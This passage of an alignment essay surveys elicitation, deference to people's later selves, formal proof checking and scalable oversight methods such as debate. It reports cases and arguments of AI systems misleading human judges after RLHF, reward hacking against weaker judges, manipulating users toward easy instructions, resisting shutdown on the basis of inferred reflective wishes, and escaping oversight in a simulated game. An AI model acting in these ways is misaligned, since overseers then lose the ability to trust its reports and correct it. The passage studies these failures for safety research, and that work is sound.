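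Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, examined a case closer to an ambiguity between two goals. They tested ways of getting a language model to identify true statements without correct labels for the task itself. One method learned from easy statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then added another feature that the model could follow instead of truth. When the feature was a character in school mathematics problems who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than five points when the feature was extra punctuation, and less than two when it was a change of tense.

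The character's opinion plays the same role here as brightness in the tank story. "True" and "what the character agrees with" are different rules, but easy examples with no such character fit both. Anyone who notices the problem can fix it by adding an easy sum that the character gets wrong. But Canavan and colleagues point out that in real use, people may be unable to detect the feature the model is following.

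Training on the easy number comparisons sometimes transferred surprisingly well. In another test, a method trained only on those comparisons had to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. It ranked a randomly chosen safe sequence above a randomly chosen malicious one 87% of the time with a large model, but only 67% with a smaller one, where chance would give 50%. None of the methods reliably identified questions without a definite answer. They assigned about as much confidence to their verdicts on contested political claims as to those on mathematics.

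Somebody has to evaluate a hard task to find out whether training on easier tasks has worked for it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses this problem for AI systems that do alignment research. It considers training them on easier tasks in the hope that their performance carries over to hard ones, and suggests that researchers could validate this approach by getting better at evaluating the hard tasks. For outcomes outside U, people would have to become able to evaluate those outcomes, and they were asked easier questions because they couldn't.

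## Is it enough to ask about consequences that people understand?

People may not need to judge an unfamiliar outcome if they can judge what it would do to them. Someone in the tenth century who knew nothing about gases could still say whether they wanted a cool room. Christiano has argued that events people can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences that people do understand, so a system could ask about those consequences and leave out the rest.

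If this is right, people can accept help they can't understand. Christiano imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument about physics that no one understands. If people reject every such design, they give up much of what the AI could do for them. To accept one, they have to judge it by its effects.

### The tiny machines

In 2021 Christiano tried the idea on a difficult case. An AI's plan involves building tiny machines that people have no concept of. When the AI translates the plan into human terms, the translation leaves out the machines and describes what looks like an ordinary future in which people run their own affairs. But the machines could easily overpower everyone, and computers built from them are steering events. People who ask "Are we in control?" will be told yes. They may also be wrong about whether they are free to think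 things through, because the machines could be manipulating their thoughts.

Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem. He later came to think, without much confidence, that it is probably manageable unless something else goes wrong first. His main reason is that people don't have to evaluate the machines. They can ask the AI to keep them safe, let them deliberate well, and preserve their options until they decide what they want. If their deliberation goes well, they will eventually learn about the machines and everything else the AI knows, so they can leave it to their later selves to decide whether they are really in control.

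The machines could still do serious harm by interfering with the deliberation. Christiano answers that people have preferences, in human terms, about how they deliberate. The machines can violate these preferences only by having some effect that human terms can describe. For example, they might slightly bias events in the brain that people take to be random, so that people eventually choose to make as many paperclips as possible. People could recognise the violation by learning that the supposedly random events systematically favour paperclips, even without knowing how the machines bias them.

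People would need the AI's help to learn even that much. Suppose a million events in the brain would normally each go either way with equal probability, and the machines raise the chance of the result that favours paperclips to 50.5%. Someone who knew which result favoured paperclips in each case would count about 505,000 such results instead of the expected 500,000, a difference of ten standard deviations. But if the favoured result is a neuron firing in half of the cases and a neuron staying quiet in the other half, the expected number of firings doesn't change, so anyone without the AI's knowledge would see only noise.

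The AI might look only a few weeks ahead, while the harm takes decades. Christiano replies that an AI that causes such harm, or can prevent it, must somehow be reasoning about the long-term effects. People need access to the conclusions of that reasoning, which don't have to mention the machines. This seems right for harm that some system intends or foresees. It doesn't protect against a side effect that no one has predicted, because an honest AI would have nothing to report.

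The argument also requires that people's own AI be about as capable as any system working against them, and that it report what it believes, even when hacked sensors would mislead a person. Christiano worried more about getting honest reports than about the missing concepts.

### Questions with one right answer

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) discuss how to get an AI to report honestly. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond with machinery too complicated for the owner to follow. The owner asks only whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

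Narrow elicitation is limited to questions that already mean something to the person asking and whose right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what was happening. The AI doesn't have to explain new concepts, but important events may happen that people have no way to ask about.

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that asking about consequences people understand is enough, because questions about safety have clear answers as long as things are going well. If it is unclear whether people are alive or healthy, something has already gone wrong, so people can reject the plan without settling the borderline case.

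Christiano and colleagues mainly want to learn why a predicted future looks normal. A camera may show a healthy woman because she is healthy, because the camera is pointing at a moving picture of her, or because tiny computers now control some of her neurons. The AI doesn't have to describe the computers. They would even accept "it just happened by chance" as an answer, as long as the AI doesn't give the ordinary explanation when that explanation is false.

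An example with two people, Alice and Bob, illustrates the limit. Alice asks Bob to pick a random number from 1 to 10, and he says 7. If tiny machines in his brain tipped the choice, "randomness" is still an acceptable explanation, because nobody expected a fuller one. She then asks him for the capital of France, and he says Paris. If a machine in a hollowed-out part of his brain produced that answer, it would be plainly false to say he said Paris because he learned it at school.

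By accepting "randomness" in Bob's case, Christiano and colleagues give up part of Christiano's earlier hope. The paperclip machines also worked through events that people regard as random, but he had expected an AI to be able to report the bias. The group concedes that narrow elicitation can't distinguish noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand. Narrow elicitation could reveal that people who look happy on camera are dead, but it might miss a plan to change what living people will want in twenty years.

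### Leaving the rest to later selves

Some questions are far too hard for narrow elicitation. Deciding whether an alien form of life matters morally, for instance, might require concepts that no one has yet. Christiano and colleagues suggest that people could pass such questions along a chain of later selves:

1. The AI predicts several versions of tomorrow. In one it locks the door and the person gets fed, and in another it leaves the door unlocked and the person misses a meal.
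2. The person asks narrow questions about these futures and chooses the later self to whom they would rather delegate.
3. The AI predicts whom that later self would choose in the same way, and repeats this many times.
4. It then takes the action that it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

The AI doesn't need to know in any detail what people in the distant future will think. It can assume that they will want to be alive and have some say in what happens, so it keeps people safe and gathers resources they can later use however they decide. Christiano and colleagues assume that an AI can do this fairly easily while it pursues complicated plans, and that people will accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for them to make up their minds.

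Small mistakes in the chain could accumulate. Suppose each daily handover has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong in a way that no later self can notice or undo. Over thirty years, or about 11,000 days, the probability of avoiding any such mistake is 0.9999¹¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly one in three. Christiano and colleagues answer that people already live with this risk, since everyone's choices today affect what kind of person they will be tomorrow. That answer is reasonable if life continues much as before, but if AI rapidly changes the conditions people live in, their past experience is a less reliable guide to how often the handovers will fail.

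In the paper's own example, a slightly different atmosphere might cause no immediate trouble but slowly drive people mad. By the time the damage was large, it might be so unlike anything in present experience that an observer could not recognize it as damage. The paper suggests that an AI should, where possible, keep people in the conditions they are adapted to. This requires only a rough idea of which changes might matter, but it rules out some harmless changes.

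Irreversible harm is harder to handle. If an AI expects a new chemical to make people's grandchildren infertile, it can tell them so plainly, and they can refuse. But if people must learn new concepts before they can understand the harm, they may recognise it only when they can no longer reverse it.

### When someone steers the later selves

Deferring to people's later selves is dangerous if another party can choose what those selves believe. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement selected by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. The viewer can look back over those years and find nothing wrong, and an AI that defers to the viewer's considered opinion will help make paperclips.

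Their tentative remedy is to compare the viewer's judgment with the judgments they would have reached after seeing other advertisements. Beforehand, the viewer didn't care which of the many possible advertisements they saw. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 would have led them to reject a future full of paperclips, and only the one they saw led them to embrace it. The AI should then follow the judgment they would have reached in the other 999 cases. It doesn't have to explain how the manipulation works or even establish that there was any.

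This comparison requires the AI to work out what would have happened if other people or systems had acted differently, and the report says that this may remain an open problem even if narrow elicitation works. The comparison can also give the wrong result. If most possible atmospheres drive people mad, most possible later selves are mad, and the one who breathed ordinary air looks like the exception. Christiano and colleagues add the presumption in favour of familiar conditions to address this.

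That presumption doesn't help someone who changes their mind for a rare but good reason. For example, the first person in a society to be convinced that slavery is wrong might be persuaded by a chance conversation. In most of her possible futures, that conversation never happens and she goes on accepting slavery. An AI that sided with the majority of these possible future selves would discard the insight that made one of them wiser, even though the reason for deferring to later selves was that they would know better.

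### Can people afford to decide later?

People's later selves also need enough power to act on their conclusions. If systems with simple goals gain control of most resources while people are still deliberating, those people may work out what they want but be unable to achieve it.

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gives a reason to think people can safely wait. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if they can decide later what to use it for. Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, had argued that if humans hold 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI holds 1%, the humans can split into 99 groups, each as effective as the AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with as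 much influence as the AI, which leaves humans with 99% of the total.

Christiano says that the assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to work with, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may be able to build smart AIs but not aligned ones. Another is that people also want to enjoy the present. Suppose an unaligned AI starts with 1% of the resources and invests all of it in the future, while humans invest only a tenth of their 99%. The AI then has 1 unit invested against the humans' 9.9, so its share of the influence rises from 1% to about 9%.

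People also have more to lose than an AI that cares only about paperclips. The AI can threaten to release a plague, and humans can't make an equivalent threat. In a reply to Christiano's post, Lukas Finnveden points out that Taylor's argument works only if one side's loss is always the other's gain, whereas in the real world both sides can lose.

Another critic uses a small game to show how this matters. Player A values winning at 3, a win for B at 2 and a joint loss at 0. Player B values winning at 3 and anything else at 0. Starting with A, each player can surrender, which gives the other the win, pass, or press a button that gives the presser a 60% chance of winning and otherwise makes both lose. If both pass, they have equal chances of winning. On B's turn, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and passing only 1.5, so B will press. A can therefore expect 1.8 from pressing, 1.2 from passing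 and 2 from surrendering. A surrenders, although both players have the same button, because only A prefers the other player's win to a joint loss.

Wei Dai, who has written widely on AI alignment, raises a different objection. An AI that serves its user's current preferences may be unable to compete with one that plans freely for the long term. He compares this to playing chess against a superhuman opponent. The player may realise that the opponent is gaining better positions but can do nothing about it without handing every move to their own chess program. Christiano answers that the preferences he has in mind are broad ones, such as wanting to gain influence to use later. His AI would look for ways to gain that influence as skilfully as the unaligned AI pursues its own goal.

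Christiano's use of "preferences" includes those that people would hold after reflecting properly, which raises the question of who is in charge until then. The commenter riceissa objects that people who have reflected will disagree with their present selves about many things, so an AI that follows the reflective view will often make its actual user unhappy. Wei Dai adds that such an AI might resist shutdown if it believed, rightly or wrongly, that the user would on reflection want it to keep running. Christiano accepts that it may be wise to make an AI always accept correction, even when people would on reflection prefer otherwise. That would protect people from an AI that had misjudged their reflective views, but it would sometimes overrule views the AI had judged correctly.

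### Harms that never reach people

The consequences discussed so far have all been for people. But many people also care about other beings, and a plan could greatly harm them without affecting any human. Suppose an AI runs its factories using billions of small programs that suffer. The factories work, people are safe and well fed, and nobody has interfered with people's deliberation.

Anyone can state the preference "Don't cause suffering", but whether the programs suffer may have no unambiguous answer in present human terms, so narrow elicitation leaves that question out. People's later selves might understand consciousness well enough to answer it, but by then the programs would have been running for years. Deferring to later judgement therefore fails for beings the AI creates in the meantime, though it works for those that don't exist yet.

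People who avoid such harm could also lose influence. Wei Dai suggests that the best way for an unaligned AI to gain resources may involve large numbers of programs that suffer, or that the AI may create them deliberately so that more scrupulous competitors can't copy its strategy. Christiano replied that he wasn't sure whether this was possible. In a talk on the long-term future, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues more broadly that values such as beauty, consciousness and the prevention of suffering may compete badly with "locust-like" systems that seek only growth and power, even if people have solved the technical problem of alignment.

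### Theorems that nobody has followed

In mathematics, for example, people can accept a result without understanding how it was reached. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes every definition and every step of a proof as code. A small program then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Anyone who trusts that program and accepts the starting assumptions can believe the theorem without reading the proof.

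AI has recently made this much more useful. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing open problems. Quartz (2026) reported that all ten came with complete Lean proofs, none of which used "sorry", the word Lean accepts in place of a missing step.

A release two months later was far larger and less thoroughly checked. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation that gave the model about 4,000 problems, and an average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports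 that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version.

A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) describes. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction in two others that depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 more. Accounts differ about who found the problems. The later Infobae article credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found them. Lean would have rejected a proof that relied on the faulty step.

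These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that isn't necessarily the error rate, because the reports don't say how many of the others anyone has checked closely. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs without a Lean version. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formally verified proof.

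Some of the papers are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague tried to read one about a favourite problem of his and found it so unintelligible that he would have binned it had he received it as a journal editor. If Lean had checked the proof, he could have believed the theorem without following the paper. Otherwise he would have to work through the paper or trust the model.

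Even a complete check covers only the proof. As Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* points out, mathematicians still have to assess the assumptions and the significance of a result. They also have to make sure that the formal statement says what they meant. The twin prime conjecture, for example, holds that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. These two statements look much alike:

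- For every whole number n from 0 upwards, there is a whole number p ≥ 0 such that p > n **and** both p and p + 2 are prime.
- For every whole number n from 0 upwards, there is a whole number p ≥ 0 such that **if** p > n, then both p and p + 2 are prime.

The first expresses the conjecture. The second is trivially true, because we can choose p = 0, which is never greater than n, so the condition after "if" is never met. Lean would accept a very short, correct proof of the second statement, but we would learn nothing about twin primes from it.

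A mathematician can catch this mistake by reading one line, however long the proof is. In the report's terms, the statement is in U even when the proof isn't. Checking the statement gets harder when it depends on dozens of unfamiliar definitions, any of which could contain a similar mistake. If a machine chose the problem, it is also unclear whose meaning the statement should match. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine on this point, according to Infobae.

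For plans that affect the world, people would need a formal definition of staying safe and free to deliberate, and a reliable model of the world in which to prove that a plan meets it. Suppose they defined being in control as holding the offices, owning the property and giving the orders. An AI could give a valid proof that its plan met this definition even if the tiny machines decided what orders people gave.

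## Can AI assistance make the hard questions answerable?

A proof checker helps only with formally stated claims, and few questions about what people want are stated formally. *Scalable oversight* methods are meant to let people supervise systems whose work they could not judge unaided, and many of them have an AI help the person judging. If these methods work, they could bring a disambiguation query into the comprehensible set, U. But the AI can also mislead the person, and a confident wrong answer may do more damage than "I can't tell".

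### How well people judge AI work unaided

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judged models' work before and after the models went through RLHF (training on human preferences). The models were small even then. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. Another wrote programs, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked.

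After the training, people approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the work was hardly more likely to be correct. The table shows how often people misjudged the work and how often they approved it when it was wrong.

| Task and source of training signal | Misjudged, before → after | Wrong work approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
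| Passages, general chat preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, people did worse than chance. The trained models invented statistics to support wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests people tried but failed in general. Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness instead, and those models misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the training signal was at fault.

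The passages were far too long for most people to read in three minutes, and readers without a time limit had already established the right answers. These cases were outside U only because people were short of time. The results don't show how people would judge work based on science they have never learned.

Newer studies also find that people miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked ratings that an AI system had given to teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted, and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. At these rates, if one rating in twenty were wrong, about four in five of their objections would be mistaken. Noticing a problem also didn't necessarily lead the experts to change their own ratings, which they revised in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

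People are also poor at knowing when they have checked something properly. On one problem in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), 80.0% of participants were confident that they could prove a solution correct, but only 47.8% got it right. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of people checking the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. A new display listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy.

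### Three ways to help with one question

Suppose a town asks a system to rid its lake of a pollutant. The system has two hypotheses about the goal, "remove the pollutant" and "remove the pollutant and keep the lake's wildlife alive". It finds that it could build a bacterium from mirror-image molecules that would feed on the pollutant, and asks the mayor whether releasing it would count as success. She has never heard of such an organism. The important fact is that the tiny animals that eat ordinary bacteria can't digest this one, so it would spread and starve the fish.

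*Decomposition* breaks her question into smaller ones:

1. Would the bacterium remove the pollutant?
2. What keeps the number of ordinary bacteria in the lake down?
3. Would that also work on this bacterium?
4. If not, what would happen to the fish?
5. Does the mayor accept that result?

Assistants can answer the first four questions, breaking them down further where necessary. Only the fifth is about what she wants, and she can answer it without knowing any chemistry. The weak point is that the list may omit a question. If nobody thinks to ask the third, she will approve the plan even if every answer she gets is correct.

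*Iterated amplification*, which Christiano and others proposed in 2018, turns decomposition into a training method. A person answers hard questions with help from several copies of an AI model, and the developers train a new model to give the same answers by itself. Copies of the new model then help the person with harder questions, and the process repeats. Each model is meant to inherit the judgement of a well-assisted person, but it can also inherit mistakes.

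*Critique* gives the mayor a second system that looks for flaws in the proposal. She might learn from it that the safety trial lasted only a month and that nothing in the lake can eat the bacterium. Checking an objection is usually easier than finding it, just as readers of the copied novel could recognise the plagiarism once somebody showed them the original. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, cite earlier studies in which critiques from AI models helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, though the models sometimes invented problems. One of those studies also found that larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticise, so it isn't obvious whether flaws will become easier or harder to find as models improve.

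*Debate* adds a second helper that has to answer the objections. One helper tells the mayor that the lake's tiny animals will keep the bacterium in check, and its opponent replies that they can't digest it. The first cites a trial in which they did, and the opponent points out that the trial used ordinary bacteria. The mayor can settle the argument by looking up which strain the trial used, without learning why mirror-image molecules are hard to digest.

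*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from software. Two systems argue about a large change to a program until the only question left is which version of a library is installed. A person can check that without understanding the rest of the change.

If a claim depends on two smaller claims, each of those depends on two more, and so on for 20 levels, there are about a million claims at the bottom. A debate follows a single path through them, with the honest debater picking the claim that contains the error at each level, so the person has to check only one claim. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 and proved that, in an idealised version, a judge with limited computing power can correctly decide problems far more complex than it could solve alone.

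The proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater can always find the error. It also assumes the judge is right about the final claim. Debate can enlarge U only if the argument ends in something the mayor already understands or can learn quickly.

### Errors that neither side can find

A dishonest debater can take advantage of an honest opponent with limited computing power. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime. The opponent has run a test that proves it isn't, but the test doesn't find its factors. The dishonest debater then splits the claim into 1,000 smaller claims, each that the number has no factor in a particular range. If the number is the product of two large primes, and the ranges stop at its square root, exactly one of these claims is false. Neither debater knows which, so the opponent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of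 challenging the false one. If the opponent challenges any other, the judge finds nothing wrong.

This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*. The honest debater could get around it here by explaining the test, but many questions have no such shortcut. An argument that the mirror-image bacterium is safe might depend on thousands of claims about its chemistry, one of which is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that the problem arose naturally in experiments that Barnes described in 2020.

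One solution is to make the debaters write out a complete argument that a person could check anywhere. That gives up much of the efficiency that made debate attractive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose *prover-estimator debate* instead, in which the two sides have different jobs:

1. The prover divides a claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
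3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says that it is too high or too low.
4. They debate that claim in the same way, until they reach one that a person can judge.

The estimator doesn't have to find the error. With the 600-digit number, it can give every part a probability of 99.9%, which allows for one false part in a thousand. Suppose the prover says that one of these figures is too low. Under a simple scoring rule, it gains 0.001 if the part is true and loses 0.999 if the part is false. A prover that doesn't know where the factor lies can only choose at random, and its total over all 1,000 choices would be

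999 × 0.001 − 1 × 0.999 = 0.

The prover therefore gains nothing on average from hiding an error it can't find itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which an honest estimator wins on average with computing power comparable to the prover's.

Some correct arguments lose too. If a claim is true only when all 1,000 of its parts are true, lowering the probability of each part from 100% to 99.9% could lower the probability of the whole claim from 100% to zero, because exactly one part might always be false, with each part equally likely to be the false one. The prover therefore has to find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on such small changes. For the lake, several independent trials would be better than one long chain of chemical reasoning. If the prover can't find a stable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim,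 and the mayor would lose a good plan but would not approve a bad one.

The researchers found and corrected an error in how an early version of the main theorem defined stability. The theorem assumes that people can reliably answer the small questions at the end of a debate. Experiments are needed to test whether people reach better verdicts after a debate.

### Debates in front of people

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on questions rather like the mayor's. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, including mirror-image life, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. Each pair had one true statement and one false one. The five experiments had 507 participants in total. In the basic version, participants picked the statement they believed,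 read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then picked again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. Other participants talked to and could question a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, possibly the false one. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain.

The researchers deliberately recruited about equal numbers of people with correct and incorrect general beliefs about each topic, so the starting figures don't measure what the public knows. The debate group also started about ten points behind the other group. A group that starts below 50% can rise to 50% just by switching to guesses, so the comparison probably makes debate look more effective than it is. Even after the debate, about 42% of people chose the false statement.

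Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when Carro and colleagues grouped participants and weighted their votes by confidence. Letting the groups discuss the debate afterwards did not raise it further. Confident people were also right more often. Of the judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were correct, but these made up little more than a quarter of the total. A system that acted only on these judgments would discard most of the answers it collected and still be wrong a quarter of the time.

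### Debates in front of weaker models

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a weaker AI model as the judge, in place of a person who knows less than the system they supervise. These models are imperfect substitutes. Carro and colleagues' debate transcripts helped people, but when the same transcripts were shown to models that hadn't been given any prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

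Elasky and colleagues looked for what makes the difference. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, and a second copy of it, acting as critic, gave a verdict on whether each solution was right. A weaker model then judged the solution. For comparison, the stronger model defended its solution to the judge with no critic. In three of five pairs of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The other two pairs showed no benefit.

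The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what it said. In the two unsuccessful pairs, judges checked much less once a critic was present and treated its objection as one more opinion to summarise. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. But people could easily make the same mistake, for example if the mayor reported that "the experts disagree" instead of looking up the bacterial strain. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds made no measurable difference.

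That result concerns help with a finished answer. Training is harder, because a model can learn to exploit its judge's mistakes, as the models in the RLHF study did. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. When the model also learned to play a critic that argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when the researchers trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last figures.

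Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training. They also had to limit critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers think training with debate will probably lead to this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the debaters, although a short limit can also keep out a good argument.

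### How far can help stretch?

AI assistance could raise c_u, the level of capability at which a system's best option becomes too hard for people to judge. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly supervision fails as a system's capability outgrows its supervisor's. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to detect or stop a "Houdini". In debate, the Guard is the judge. In the other three, it looks for the killer in the party game Mafia, a hidden flaw in a program, or signs that a simulated AI is trying to escape.

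They gave each model ratings like those of chess players. If the Guard's rating for a game is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

The Guard has an even chance of winning when the ratings are equal, and a 1 in 11 chance when it is rated 400 points lower. But a 400-point lead in general capability may not mean a 400-point lead in every game. In most of the debate tests, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. In the programming game, more capable models improved more as attackers than as defenders.

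Engels and colleagues then estimated the chance of success for nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. With a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first supervisor and the final system, the estimates were:

| Game | Chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
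| Hidden flaws in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

All these rates fell further for stronger systems. Debate did best by a wide margin, but it succeeded only slightly more than half the time. All the players were models, and nobody has measured the mayor on the same scale, so we can't use the figures to work out how capable an AI would have to be before she stopped being a useful judge. They do suggest that help widens the range of questions people can answer but doesn't remove the limit, and that the range depends heavily on the form of the task. The debate estimate also assumes that the debaters oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

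### Who writes the question?

In the lake example, the system that asks the question also chooses its wording. It could ask the mayor, "May I use a living cleaner that removes 99% of the pollutant and doesn't harm swimmers?" Or it could ask, "May I release an organism that nothing in the lake can eat?" Both descriptions could be true, but she would probably say yes to the first and no to the second. An assistant that breaks down the question or selects the evidence could influence her answer in a similar way.

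Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that an advanced system has a reason to use this power even if its makers have succeeded in getting it to follow instructions. The system predicts greater success when its instructions are easier to carry out, so it has an incentive to influence people towards giving it easy ones unless its designers prevent this. "Remove the pollutant" is easier than "remove the pollutant and keep the wildlife alive", so the system would do better by its own standards if the mayor said she meant the first. This argument is about incentives and doesn't show that any existing system behaves this way. It applies most directly to a system whose goal is to complete whatever task it receives. A system whose goal is to find out which task the mayor had in mind would have less reason to influence her answer.

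There is better evidence that AI could push her. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 listeners for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In one, leading AI models and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, used text chat to try to change people's opinions on British policy. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing, but the AI moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. In a later experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place. The AI still moved opinions 4.1 points further than they did.

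This advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation under those limits and about 37 without them. Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims listeners heard had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other party had lied or made things up.

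The AI also affected what people did. When it competed with professional fundraisers to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to charity, it raised about 15 pence more per person.

Hackenburg and colleagues had told the AI to persuade, so their results show that it can change opinions, but not whether it would when asked to explain something neutrally. Its influence also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This decline would hardly help the mayor if the system released the bacterium on the day she answered.

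### Do opposing helpers cancel each other out?

The people in those persuasion experiments heard only one side. Supporters of debate can reply that two equally skilled helpers would push the mayor in opposite directions, so their tricks would roughly cancel out and the mayor would decide based on the evidence. This fits the results of Carro and colleagues, in which people became more accurate after a debate but not after talking to a single adviser.

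Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens if only one side uses tricks. They generated 68 versions of debates about who was guilty in four detective stories. In most versions, one side exploited a known weakness in human judgement by padding its speeches, using jargon, making bad arguments that sound convincing, or taking advantage of first impressions. This side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. Each of 369 people read one debate and gave a verdict.

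The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them, so the presence of an opponent did not cancel their effect. The study was too small to establish an effect for any one trick. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six AI models in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction, so typical rhetoric may have less effect.

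The design also put debate at a disadvantage because Liu and colleagues rewrote only the speeches of the side that used the trick. The opponent could dispute the facts of the case but couldn't respond to the trick. A better opponent might have warned readers that a speech was mostly padding, and this might have worked. The 30% of people who correctly identified the biased side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But people who notice a trick may be more careful readers, so this doesn't prove that warnings would help.

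Speaking order mattered more than the tricks. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Developers can deal with this by showing half the judges the debate in one order and the other half the reverse. An order effect is harder to remove when only one person, such as the mayor, can say what was meant, because reading the debate in one order affects how that person reads it in the other.

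The evidence supports a weaker version of the reply. Opposing helpers can cancel a bias if both can exploit it equally or if one can expose the other's use of it. Word limits help with length and would also remove much of the advantage AI gained from making so many claims. But two helpers don't cancel a bias they share. If they argue about whether to release the bacterium, both may fail to mention that the town could filter the water instead, because an opponent rewarded only for winning has no reason to improve the question.

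### Facts and intentions

These experiments measured accuracy against a known answer, such as the name of the culprit or the solution to a mathematics problem. When a system asks which goal a person meant, the answer depends on that person. None of the experiments tested whether AI assistance helps people answer this kind of question better.

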